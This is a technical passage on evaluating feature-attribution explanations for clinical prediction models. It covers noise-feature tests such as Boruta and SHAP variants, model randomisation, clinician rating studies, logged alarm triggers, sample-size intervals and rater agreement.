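For an LSTM, which has no columns to shuffle, an evaluator could insert an invented code at random points in the records, about as often as a real code occurs.

### Shadow features

Boruta, a 2010 method for selecting inputs, calls shuffled copies of the inputs shadow features. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the steps. Boruta creates a shadow of every input, trains a model on the originals and shadows together, and gives a hit to each original that is more important than the most important shadow. It repeats this many times, reshuffling the shadows each time. Boruta confirms an input if it has significantly more hits than half the number of rounds and rejects it if it has significantly fewer. With 20 rounds, for example, 18 hits would be enough to confirm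 an input, because a fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 20 only about once in 5,000 attempts. An input with 10 hits would remain undecided.

Boruta uses the best of many shadows because a useless candidate is less likely to beat many noisy inputs than one. If the candidate and $k$ noisy inputs are equally likely to rank in any order, the candidate beats all the noise with probability $1/(k+1)$. If 500 of 1,000 candidate codes are useless, a cut-off from one random column would let through about 250 of them on average in a single round, and a cut-off from five columns about 83. With a shadow for each of the 1,000 codes, the average falls to about 0.5. In one clinical dataset in *Efficient Analysis of COVID-19 Clinical Data using Machine Learning Models* (2021), Boruta kept 7 of 18 inputs.

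Boruta originally measured importance with random forests, which average many decision trees, but later methods use SHAP. Madakkatel and Hyppönen (2024), in *LLpowershap*, compare several:

- BorutaShap ranks the inputs and their shadows by SHAP importance.
- Powershap adds one random column, retrains the model repeatedly with new random numbers, and compares each input's average importance with the values the random column received.
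- Shapicant leaves the inputs alone and shuffles the outcomes, which turns every input into noise. It then compares each input's real importance with its importance under shuffled outcomes.
- LLpowershap, the researchers' own method, adds five random columns with differently shaped distributions and uses the strongest one in each round. It applies Shapley values to the model's error, so an input gets credit for bringing predictions closer to what actually happened.

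Madakkatel and Hyppönen tested the methods on simulated data in which they knew which inputs were informative. The table shows results for 5,000 records with 500 inputs. The middle column covers the case with 165 informative inputs, and the last column averages over simulations with different numbers of informative inputs.

| Method | Informative inputs found, out of 165 | Noisy inputs let through, on average |
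|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 157 | 0.88 |
| Powershap | 154 | 3.92 |
| BorutaShap | 67 | 0.04 |
| Shapicant | 79 | 1.04 |

BorutaShap selected almost no noise but missed 98 informative inputs, so an input that falls below a strict cut-off may still be useful. Redundancy can also make an informative input rank low. When several inputs are perfectly correlated, XGBoost uses only one and the others get an attribution of zero.

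The researchers acknowledge that the simulation was easy, and they used default settings. On real data from the UK Biobank, with more than 2,800 inputs for predicting cancer, BorutaShap kept 18 inputs, powershap 30, LLpowershap 41 and shapicant 117, and nobody knows which selection is closest to the truth.

### Measuring the separation

A cut-off depends entirely on the strongest noisy input. A measure of separation uses all of them: it is the probability that a randomly chosen candidate outranks a randomly chosen noisy input. With $m$ candidates whose importance figures are $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $n$ noisy inputs with figures $b_1, \dots, b_n$, it is

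$$A = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the AUC again, applied to inputs instead of patients. A value of 1 means that every candidate outranks all the noise, and 0.5 is what a random ranking would score on average.

Here are ten invented figures for the readmission model, in percentage points of risk.

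| Input | Type | Mean absolute attribution | Noisy inputs it outranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | candidate | 6.0 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | candidate | 4.5 | 4 |
| Diuretic | candidate | 2.0 | 4 |
| Eye examination | noise | 1.5 | – |
| Kidney disease | candidate | 1.2 | 3 |
| Diabetes | candidate | 0.6 | 3 |
| Random column | noise | 0.4 | – |
| Shuffled heart failure | noise | 0.3 | – |
| Appendectomy | candidate | 0.2 | 1 |
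| Shuffled pneumonia | noise | 0.1 | – |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and the candidate ranks higher in 19 of them, so the separation is 19/24, or 0.79. A random ranking of the ten inputs would score at least that high about 9% of the time. Without the eye examination, the candidate ranks higher in 16 of 18 pairs, and the separation rises to 0.89. The cut-off changes more, falling from 1.5 to 0.4, and the number of candidates above it rises from three to five.

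With real records, even a perfect explanation may not reach 1, because some candidates are probably useless too. If a share $p$ of the candidates are informative and always outrank the noise, while the rest rank like noise, the expected separation is $p + (1-p)/2$. If half the candidates are informative, this is 0.75. A low score therefore doesn't by itself show that an explanation is bad. The measure is most useful for comparing methods on the same model and inputs.

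Simulations avoid this problem because every candidate is informative by design. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), SHAP scored 0.82 on data with 2,000 records and 50 inputs, five of them informative. A version that uses out-of-bag records, the ones a given tree in a random forest did not see in training, scored 0.85. Loecher had earlier used the same rule to generate outcomes, but with 1,000 records and trees that could keep splitting down to a single record. SHAP scored only 0.66 there, or 0.73 on out-of-bag records. Tree depth may explain part of the difference, since *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found that SHAP's bias towards noise increases with depth. The standard importance measure for random forests scored 0.10 in Loecher's test, so noise usually outranked the informative inputs.

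### What a failure can mean

Suppose the eye examination ranks fourth, as in the table. The model may have learned a chance pattern involving eye examinations, which the explanation correctly shows. The attribution method may instead have assigned importance to an input that the model does not use. Or eye examinations may really help to predict readmission, in which case the evaluator was wrong to call them noise.

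Loecher's analysis of *Titanic* survival illustrates the first possibility. A random forest used passengers' age, sex, ticket class and an arbitrary ID number to predict who survived, and SHAP gave the ID a clearly non-zero importance. The ID remained important under a closely related attribution method even after Loecher had shuffled it, so its importance did not depend on information hidden in the numbering. Yet shuffling the ID among passengers outside the training data hardly affected the forest's accuracy.

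The forest did split on the ID, so changing a passenger's ID could change the prediction, and a faithful explanation has to show that. Loecher nevertheless treats the ID's importance as a flaw in SHAP. Absolute SHAP values measure how far an input moves the predictions, whether or not the direction is right, so computing them only for out-of-bag passengers did not solve the problem. Multiplying each out-of-bag value by the outcome (1 for survivors, 0 for the others) before averaging did, because the ID raised and lowered survivors' predictions about equally and its contributions cancelled out.

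Two experiments help distinguish the explanations. In the first, the evaluator keeps the model fixed, shuffles the suspicious input's values among unseen patients, and records how the predictions and their accuracy change. In the second, the evaluator retrains the model without that input.

| Effect of shuffling the input | Accuracy after retraining without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
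| Predictions do not change | About the same | The model does not use the input, so the credit came from the attribution method |
| Predictions change but are no less accurate | The same or better | The model overfitted, and the explanation reports it |
| Predictions become less accurate | Lower | The input carries information that the others lack |
| Predictions become less accurate | About the same | The input carries information that others can replace |

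Neither experiment is enough by itself. Retraining without a feature produces a different model, which may rely on a substitute feature. If a model retrained without the diuretic code predicts just as well because it now relies on heart failure, the original model may still have used the diuretic code. Shuffling can create unlikely patients, such as someone on a heart drug with no heart disease, and the model's output for them may be unreliable.

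A third experiment is to replace the input with a shuffled version and retrain the model. If the shuffled version becomes equally important, chance patterns are enough to explain the original's rank. All three experiments need several repetitions, because small changes in accuracy can be due to chance.

### Credit for inputs the model never uses

An attribution method that uses the conditional value function can give credit to an input the model does not use, even when the calculation is correct. This happened with body mass index in the US health survey. Suppose a readmission model uses only heart failure and predicts a risk of 37% for patients who have it and 7% for those who don't. Ten of 100 reference patients have heart failure, so the average prediction is 10%. A code for heart clinic paperwork appears in exactly the same ten records, but the model does not use it.

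Under the conditional function, learning that a patient has the paperwork code also reveals that they have heart failure, so the expected prediction rises from 10% to 37%. Whichever code becomes known first adds 27 points, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 13.5 points. Under the interventional function, fixing the paperwork code leaves heart failure to vary as it does among the reference patients, so the average prediction stays at 10%. The paperwork code gets zero, and heart failure gets all 27 points. Any unused input gets zero under this function, because changing its value never changes the model's output, so every difference in the Shapley formula is zero.

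Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model did not use seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional function still gave them nonzero attributions. Replacing absent inputs with fixed baseline values gave the seven unused inputs attributions of zero.

They also describe an extreme case in which each of a patient's values is unique in the data. Knowing any one value then identifies the patient and so determines the prediction, which means all the inputs, including the noise, get equal attributions. Exact laboratory results could cause this problem, although treating similar values as equal reduces it.

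Some researchers consider credit for unused inputs an advantage, because it can reveal that a model has indirect access to information such as a patient's race. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this the indirect influence debate. In a noise test, random columns and shuffled copies are unlikely to get such credit, because they correlate only by chance with the inputs the model uses. A clinically irrelevant code may correlate more strongly with those inputs, so it could fail the test even though the model ignores it.

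Sarpong and Commey describe two versions of TreeSHAP. One is interventional, and the other approximates the conditional function using the share of training records that went down each branch of a tree. The second version considers only the inputs on which the trees split, so, like the first, it gives zero to an input that appears in no split. If either version gives a noisy input a nonzero value, at least one tree has split on it.

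### When apparent noise carries information

The time at which a doctor orders a blood test may be a poor choice of noise, even though it has no effect on the patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, show that it can predict survival better than the test result. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals during a one-year period in 2005 and 2006, and predicted whether each would be alive three years after that period ended.

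After adjustment for age, sex and race, whether a doctor had ordered a test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests (86%), regardless of the result. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups.

For 210 tests, the researchers also used pairs of consecutive orders. They compared models based on the results with models based on the hour, the day of the week and the time between orders. For 174 of the tests, at least one of these models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%), or 56% of all 210.

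White blood cell counts show how this happens. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%. At 4 pm, the rate was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflects their concern about the patient. When Agniel and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was a better predictor than the result for 56 of 70 tests.

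These models were deliberately simple and considered one laboratory test at a time. A model that also had the patient's diagnoses might gain less from timing. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the effect of the hour. Some of the effect may also be biological, because certain measurements vary over the day, but biological variation is easy to confuse with patterns in testing. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels that researchers first attributed to the body clock, but that was later found to come partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

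The eye examination could be informative in a similar way. It might identify people who are well enough to attend routine appointments, or people with diabetes, who need regular eye checks. Its high rank would then be correct, and the same may be true of the administrative inputs that rank high in some models of patient deterioration.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by first checking whether the chosen codes are associated with the outcome. However, keeping only codes with no association makes the test easier to pass, because the model was unlikely to rely on them. It is safer to set the cut-off with random columns or shuffled copies and to investigate any supposedly irrelevant code that ranks above it.

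### Randomising the model

Noise tests add inputs that should not matter and leave the rest of the training data intact. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead destroyed what the model had learned. They tested image classifiers, whose explanations are maps of the important pixels. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either progressively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

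When the weights became random, maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model.

After randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still looked similar to the originals, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar too. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so blank parts of an image stay blank whatever the weights are. But when the sign of the attributions was included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

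The same would happen with a network that takes code counts, which are mostly zero. With an all-zero baseline, every absent code gets an attribution of zero, whether the network is trained or random. An evaluator who runs this test on patient records should therefore compare only the codes each patient has and keep the signs of the attributions.

Later studies showed that the results depend on how researchers run the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome varies with the randomisation method and the similarity measure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the task. The researchers created images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted the correct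 object and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network.

Shuffling the outcomes works with any type of model, including XGBoost, which has no network weights to randomise. Shapicant already does this when it compares an input's real importance with its importance under shuffled outcomes.

### What a pass leaves open

If the known noise ranks low, the model probably did not rely much on those inputs, and the attribution method is not assigning importance at random. The result is weaker evidence about other useless inputs. Suppose a model has overfitted to 25 of 500 useless codes. If an evaluator picks four of the 500 at random as known noise, there is an 81% chance that all four are among the 475 that the model did not overfit to. Picking 50 instead would lower the chance of missing all 25 to about 7%.

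The test also doesn't check the order or direction of the candidates. If all six candidates in the table had outranked the noise, the separation would be 1 even with appendectomy first and heart failure last, or with every sign reversed. A method that ranked inputs by their correlation with the outcome, without using the model, could also score close to 1. Randomising the model's weights would detect that method, because its ranking would not change, but would not detect a method that responds to the weights and represents them incorrectly.

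Finally, an input can predict an outcome without causing it. The scopolamine patch in the intensive care study would easily outrank a random column because it identifies terminally ill patients, but it does not explain why they died.

A method that separates noise well may not rank the remaining events correctly. With XGBoost on the artificial records, information gain separated noise from informative events more sharply than SHAP did, but Cheong and colleagues judged that SHAP better represented the events' relative importance.

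## Checking individual cases against partial evidence

Passing the noise test shows that an explanation left out some wrong inputs, but it may still have missed the right ones. Cheong and colleagues suggested checking for this by scoring the explanations for a small number of patients by set similarity, which requires a list of each patient's true drivers. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to study a record and write the list, 30 patients would take ten hours, while the 3 million people in the Medicare sample would take a million hours.

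Even for 30 patients, a clinician's list of the relevant inputs would be partly guesswork, so researchers have looked for evidence on narrower questions. Clinicians can judge the few inputs that an explanation picks out without listing the rest. Some outcomes are defined by particular measurements, so the definition shows which measurements produced the label. Some hospital systems also log which vital sign set off an alarm.

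### Explaining a rise in risk

Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, checked explanations against clinicians' ratings for one task and against an outcome's definition for another. They wanted to help a doctor who receives an alert because a hospital patient's predicted risk of death has risen since the last ward round. The patient may have had dozens or hundreds of new test results since then. A heart rate that has been high all along may help explain the high risk, but not the increase.

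Hardt and colleagues trained LSTMs that receive one laboratory result or vital sign at a time and update the predicted risk after each. The simplest explanation assigns each result the change in risk when it arrived. These changes add up exactly to the total rise, but they are noisy and depend on the order of events. If two abnormal results raise the risk only in combination, the later one is assigned the whole increase, whereas Shapley values would split it. To reduce the noise, the researchers added a training penalty for abrupt changes in the predicted risk.

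Plain gradients have a different weakness, which is that they can give old results far too little or too much weight. In a simplified linear version of the network, the gradient for a result $k$ steps in the past contains a matrix raised to the power $k$. If that matrix were the single number 0.8, a result from 20 steps ago would count for about 1% as much as an identical new one. If it were 1.2, the old result would count for 38 times as much. LSTMs reduce this problem, and the researchers reduced it further by considering only results that arrived after the round.

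Their main proposal, temporal integrated gradients, keeps the formula for integrated gradients but replaces the all-zero baseline with a version of the patient's own record in which nothing has changed since the round. If $\hat x_{t,i}$ is the result of test $i$ at time $t$, and the round took place at $t_0$, the baseline is

$$b_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \hat x_{t,i} & \text{if } t \le t_0 \\ \text{the last result of test } i \text{ up to } t_0 & \text{if } t > t_0 \end{cases}$$

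A patient's temperature might be 99°F at noon, 100.1°F at 1 pm, 100.2°F at 2 pm and 100.9°F at 3 pm, with the doctor's round at 1:30 pm. The baseline repeats the last reading before the round, giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1°F. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the real and baseline values, so only the last two readings can receive credit. Measuring gradients at steps between the baseline and real values also reveals thresholds. If a temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F, a small change at 102°F may hardly affect the risk, even though crossing the fever threshold of 100.4°F did.

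The baseline record contains the same tests at the same times as the real one, so the attributions cover only the effect of changes in the test values. Suppose the network predicted a 20% risk at the round and now predicts 50%, but would predict 30% if all the new tests had repeated the old values. The attributions add up to 20 points, the difference between 50% and 30%. The other 10 points of the rise come from the additional tests and the passage of time, and aren't credited to any result. This is useful to a doctor who wants to know how the patient has changed, but it explains only part of the rise in the network's prediction.

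### Forty alerts rated by clinicians

Hardt and colleagues used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database. About 8% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers assumed that a doctor had finished a round 12 hours after admission, then recomputed the risk every two hours until hour 24. An alert went off if the risk had risen by a factor of at least 1.5 and was now at least 20%. They randomly selected first alerts for patients with at least 40 new events, reasoning that a doctor could read a shorter list unaided.

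One intensive care doctor and two medical students rated 40 alerts between them. They could read the patients' charts up to the 12-hour mark, then judged how strongly each new result indicated that the patient had deteriorated since then. Every method contributed its three highest-ranked results, each from a different test, and the raters saw them in random order. Precision is the share of these results that the raters accepted as evidence of deterioration.

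In the table, "new results" means a method used only results since the round, and "change" means it also subtracted the score of an earlier result from the same test. The odds ratio is the odds of death among patients with a result in a certain range, divided by the odds among other patients. The Rothman index is another statistic that links ranges of values to risk. The last column is for the kidney injury task.

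| Method | Precision of top three, mortality alerts (95% interval) | Precision of top result, kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Gradients, new results | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention, new results | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Smoothed change in risk | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio, change | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, change | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
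| Odds ratio, new results | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

The random baseline makes these scores much easier to interpret than set similarity on the Medicare claims. The raters would accept about a quarter of results chosen at random, so temporal integrated gradients clearly did better than chance. Its lead over the odds ratio is small. Of the 120 results each method selected, the raters accepted about 68 from temporal integrated gradients and 62 from the odds ratio.

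The raters accepted odds ratios almost as often as the best attribution method, even though odds ratios are calculated from patient data without using the network and could be faithful to it only by coincidence. The ratings therefore don't measure faithfulness, and a developer could get a good score from clinicians with an explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

One patient with suspected sepsis shows how the two methods differ. The patient's predicted risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. The odds ratio selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, and the raters accepted the first two. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean blood pressure of 74, and the raters accepted all three. Neither pressure was low enough by itself to require emergency action, but they had been 72 and 95 for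 hours beforehand. The attending physician who reviewed the case concluded that the odds ratio was good at finding very abnormal values, while temporal integrated gradients seemed better at finding changes from a patient's own normal level.

The oxygen level probably ranked high because patients on ventilators often have a reading of 100%. Hardt and colleagues describe a similar problem with tidal volume, the amount of air in one breath. A reading of 500 ml is normal, but it was associated with a high risk of death, partly because hospitals generally measure tidal volume only in patients with a breathing tube. But 500 ml was associated with higher risk even among those patients. Staff can set a ventilator to deliver either a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, which lets the volume vary. They choose fixed volume more often for serious cases and may switch to fixed pressure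 as a patient improves.

A faithful explanation would have to show this pattern, as with asthma in the 2015 risk model, although a rater would probably reject it. Comparing the reading with an earlier one would not always help, because switching to a fixed volume could move a patient from 430 ml to 500 ml and produce a real change for the method to report.

The researchers prevented some such conflicts by limiting explanations to an approved list of tests. They excluded drugs because norepinephrine, for example, is associated with a high risk of death even though it lowers that risk. They also excluded red blood cell distribution width because clinicians do not understand it well, although it often helps prediction. These choices made the explanations more readable and also raised their precision, because the methods had fewer chances to select something a clinician would reject.

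A more serious limitation is that the alerts came from a separate model, not from the models being explained. Hardt and colleagues did this so that alert quality would not affect the comparison of explanations, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. The sepsis patient's risk rose by a factor of only 1.4, which is below the alert threshold, so those percentages may come from one of the explained models. A hospital using this arrangement would give doctors one model's reasons for another model's alert. The figure of 0.57 shows that clinicians often found the selected results relevant to the patient, but it does not show why the alert went off.

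### An outcome defined by its measurements

For acute kidney injury, the researchers did not need raters. They labeled a patient positive if blood creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, or if urine output had stayed below 25 ml an hour for six hours. They trained models to detect the condition every three hours. For 100 randomly chosen positive cases, they counted an explanation as correct if its top-ranked result was any recent creatinine or urine measurement.

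This is stronger evidence than a clinician's opinion, because the definition specifies exactly which measurements produced the label. The methods also ranked differently. Plain gradients had been close to random on the mortality alerts but scored 0.52 here, only three cases in 100 behind the best method. The new task, the use of one result instead of three, and the use of a definition instead of raters could all have contributed.

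Even the best method named something else in 45 of the 100 cases. As with the artificial records, the model may have caused some of these errors. For example, it could have learned to rely partly on potassium, which tends to rise when the kidneys fail. The scoring was also lenient, because an explanation that named a normal creatinine result would have counted as correct even if low urine output had produced the label.

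Few clinical risk models predict an outcome like this. Readmission is defined only by the patient's return, not by a cause. The kidney injury task also involved detecting a condition that was already present. A model that predicts kidney injury two days ahead runs before the defining measurements exist, so the definition cannot show which earlier results the model should have used.

### The vital sign that set off the alarm

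A logged trigger is more suitable for models that predict future events, because it becomes available only after the prediction. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model, developed for a hospital in Brisbane. The hospital's existing warning system raises a red flag when a vital sign, such as blood pressure, crosses a fixed threshold. The model uses the previous 24 hours of data to predict whether a red flag will occur in the next two to eight hours.

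*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* used this hospital's records to test explanations. The researchers trained an XGBoost model and a neural network to predict a red flag within eight hours. They explained both models with SHAP and also applied deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP that produces only positive attributions, to the network. For each correct prediction, they compared the top-ranked input with the vital sign behind the first red flag. An input derived from that vital sign, such as its minimum or slope over time, counted as a match.

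In many cases, the top-ranked input was administrative, usually the patient's length of stay, so it could not match any vital sign. The researchers therefore reported match rates with and without these cases. They gave the rates without them only as a range of 75% to 80%, but each model's rate can be calculated from the other figures. Excluding these cases doesn't change the number of matches, so for XGBoost, 48 matches in 100 cases become 48 in 63, or 76%.

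| Model and method | Match rate, all cases | Cases led by an administrative input | Match rate without those cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The paper's discussion gives 40% instead of 37% for XGBoost, which would raise its last figure to 80%. Either way, the large gap between XGBoost and the neural network comes almost entirely from how often length of stay ranked first. When an explanation ranked a vital sign first, it was the right one about three quarters of the time for all three combinations.

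Both columns of match rates are useful. The last shows how well an explanation distinguishes among vital signs. The first is closer to a clinician's experience, since a nurse whose alert gives "length of stay" as the main reason learns little about what to check, even though that reason may be faithful to the model.

The match rates lack a baseline like the random choice in the study by Hardt and colleagues. The log could record six kinds of trigger, so picking one at random would be right 17% of the time. Always naming the most common trigger would be a better guess. If oxygen saturation caused 60% of red flags, an explanation that always named it would match in 60% of cases, regardless of the patient's data. This matters because oxygen saturation was among the three most important inputs overall for every combination in the table. Naming the vital sign currently closest to its threshold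 would be an even stricter baseline.

The study also reports that the methods agreed on a patient's top input in 84% of cases by exact name, such as minimum oxygen saturation, but in only 82% by underlying vital sign. These figures cannot both be right for the same cases, because when two methods pick the same input, they also pick the same vital sign. Grouping inputs by vital sign therefore cannot lower agreement. The researchers may have swapped the figures. They may also have left cases where length of stay was the top input out of the second figure, since length of stay does not belong to any vital sign.

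Both numbers also look too high compared with the table. If SHAP ranked an administrative input first in 37% of cases for XGBoost, and deep Taylor decomposition did so in 2.7% for the network, their top inputs must have differed in at least 34% of cases and agreed in at most 66%. This assumes that the percentages refer to the same patients, which may be wrong because each model made its own set of correct predictions, but the 84% figure is still not reliable.

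*Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports match rates of 47% to 80%. The preprint had called the rates of 75% to 80% clinically relevant and the explanations potentially reliable. The published version calls the whole range moderate and concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, although they may offer useful insights and help developers find faults in a model.

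### Why a later trigger may differ from the model's reasons

An explanation can be correct even if it names a different feature from the one that triggered the red flag. The model makes its prediction up to eight hours before the red flag, and a patient's condition can change in that time. For example, the model may respond to falling oxygen saturation, and a nurse may notice the same fall and give the patient oxygen. The saturation recovers, but the underlying illness gets worse and low blood pressure triggers the red flag. An explanation that named oxygen saturation would be faithful and medically sensible but would count as a failure.

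One illness can also affect several vital signs at once. For one patient in the 2022 study, the main contributors were low systolic blood pressure, low temperature, low heart rate and oxygenation, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of sepsis or infection. Several of these measurements could have crossed a threshold first, and the order may depend on when a nurse took each one. The benchmark counted only the first red flag, even if others followed within the eight hours.

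An explanation can match the partial evidence and still be wrong about the model. Suppose the model relied mainly on a patient's respiratory rate, but SHAP ranked oxygen saturation first because the two are correlated. If oxygen saturation then set off the alarm, an evaluator would mark the explanation correct even though the model relied mainly on respiratory rate. The evaluator can check for this by changing the patient's oxygen saturation to a normal value in the model's input and recording whether the predicted risk falls.

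The benchmark also excluded false alarms, because they have no trigger to compare the explanation with. A clinician who receives an alert does not yet know whether it is false, and a misleading explanation may do the most harm when it is. Raters can assess explanations of false alarms, since they can judge the evidence for deterioration whether or not a red flag follows.

Clinicians may not notice a wrong explanation unprompted. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, who were shown two real cases from this prediction tool. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that set off the alarm, but none of the three factors from the other method did. Such discrepancies did not greatly concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. A reviewer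 who already knows that the patient deteriorated may therefore approve an explanation too easily.

### How much a small sample can show

The uncertainty in a match rate depends mainly on the number of cases. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate in $n$ independent cases, a standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

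Suppose a reviewer examines 20 patients and the explanation gives the right trigger for 14 of them, or 70%. The centre of the interval is (0.7 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.668, and the margin is 0.187, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. This range includes all the match rates in the table for the Brisbane hospital, so a reviewer could not have distinguished the best from the worst with only 20 cases.

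| Cases | 95% interval for an observed rate of 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 40 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% |

Several ratings from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, because results from the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. Hardt and colleagues had 120 ratings for each method, three per patient, but their interval of 0.47 to 0.68 is about as wide as 85 independent ratings would give. An evaluator who calculates an interval by resampling, as they did, should resample whole patients rather than single ratings.

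Comparing two methods on the same patients is more efficient than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose that method A finds the trigger in 28 of 40 cases and method B finds it in 24. Both are right in 20 cases and wrong in 8, so only the other 12 cases help to distinguish the methods. A is right in 8 of these and B in 4. Tossing a fair coin 12 times gives a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so the reviewer has no good reason to prefer A. If A had been right in all 12, the result would have been convincing even with 40 patients.

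### Choosing the cases

A random sample is the only straightforward way to estimate how often explanations are right. In Rahman's study, the researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the prediction was accurate but the explanations varied in correctness. That was appropriate for studying clinicians' reactions, but the proportion of correct explanations among those patients can't be used to estimate the proportion in daily use. The same is true of cases that a developer picks because the explanations look impressive.

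Random sampling can miss rare but important situations, such as false alarms or patients for whom two attribution methods disagree. An evaluator can sample these separately and then weight the results. Suppose that two methods name the same top input for 900 of 1,000 alerts and different ones for the other 100. A reviewer examines 20 alerts from each group and finds that one method is right in 16 of the first 20 and 8 of the second. The simple average is 60%, but the best estimate for all alerts is

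$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 76\%$$

The evaluator should report the 40% too, because it shows that the method is unreliable when the other method disagrees. The rules for including patients also limit what the result applies to. For example, the ratings of the mortality alerts cover only first alerts in patients with at least 40 new events, so they may not apply to a patient's fifth alert or to a patient with only three new events.

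### Choosing raters and keeping their disagreements

Since clinicians often disagree about explanations, at least two of them should rate every case independently. Dividing the cases among raters saves time but makes it impossible to tell a difficult case from a strict rater. If a panel has one doctor and two students, a difference between the doctor's ratings and the students' could come from experience or personal habit. Separating the two would require several doctors and several students.

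An average acceptance rate can hide how much clinicians disagree. In an invented example, five clinicians judge ten inputs. On one panel, all five accept the same six inputs and reject the other four. On another, three clinicians accept each input and two reject it, but which three accept changes from one input to the next. The average acceptance rate is 60% on both panels. Pairs of clinicians on the first panel always agree, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 1, while pairs on the second agree only 40% of the time on average, giving a kappa of −0.25. Only the first panel supplies a usable reference list for these ten inputs.

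The evaluator should therefore publish how many raters accepted each input, along with kappa and each rater's average. The evaluator can also score each clinician's choices against the rest of the panel, then score the explanation the same way. If the clinicians match their colleagues on 65% of inputs on average, an explanation that reaches 62% agrees with the panel about as well as a typical clinician does. The same explanation might look wrong in more than a third of cases if the majority vote were treated as the truth.

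Raters should name their own reasons from the record before they see the explanation. They should then rate the explanation's inputs, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which method selected them. If the study has a logged trigger, the raters should finish before they learn what it was. Repeating a few cases later would show how consistent each rater is.

A study can report disagreements even within a small panel. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave an average rating of 4.20 on one question, with a standard deviation of 0.84. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, the only ratings that fit are 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, so four clinicians approved and one was neutral. Reporting that split is more informative than reporting the average and takes no more space.

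Combining response categories can hide how strongly raters agreed. *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* reports an agreement rate of 96.9%, which includes answers of "somewhat agree", about a fifth of the total. Five of the 162 answers were negative. For one image, only six of the nine raters agreed with the explanation, so that image accounted for three of the five negative answers. A reviewer looking for faults in the explanations should start with it.

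## Why attribution methods disagree about the same patient

Attribution methods can disagree as much as clinicians do, even about a single prediction. One method may describe the model inaccurately. Two methods can also measure different quantities, in which case both may be right. Some apparent disagreements arise because the methods were applied to different models.

### Measuring agreement

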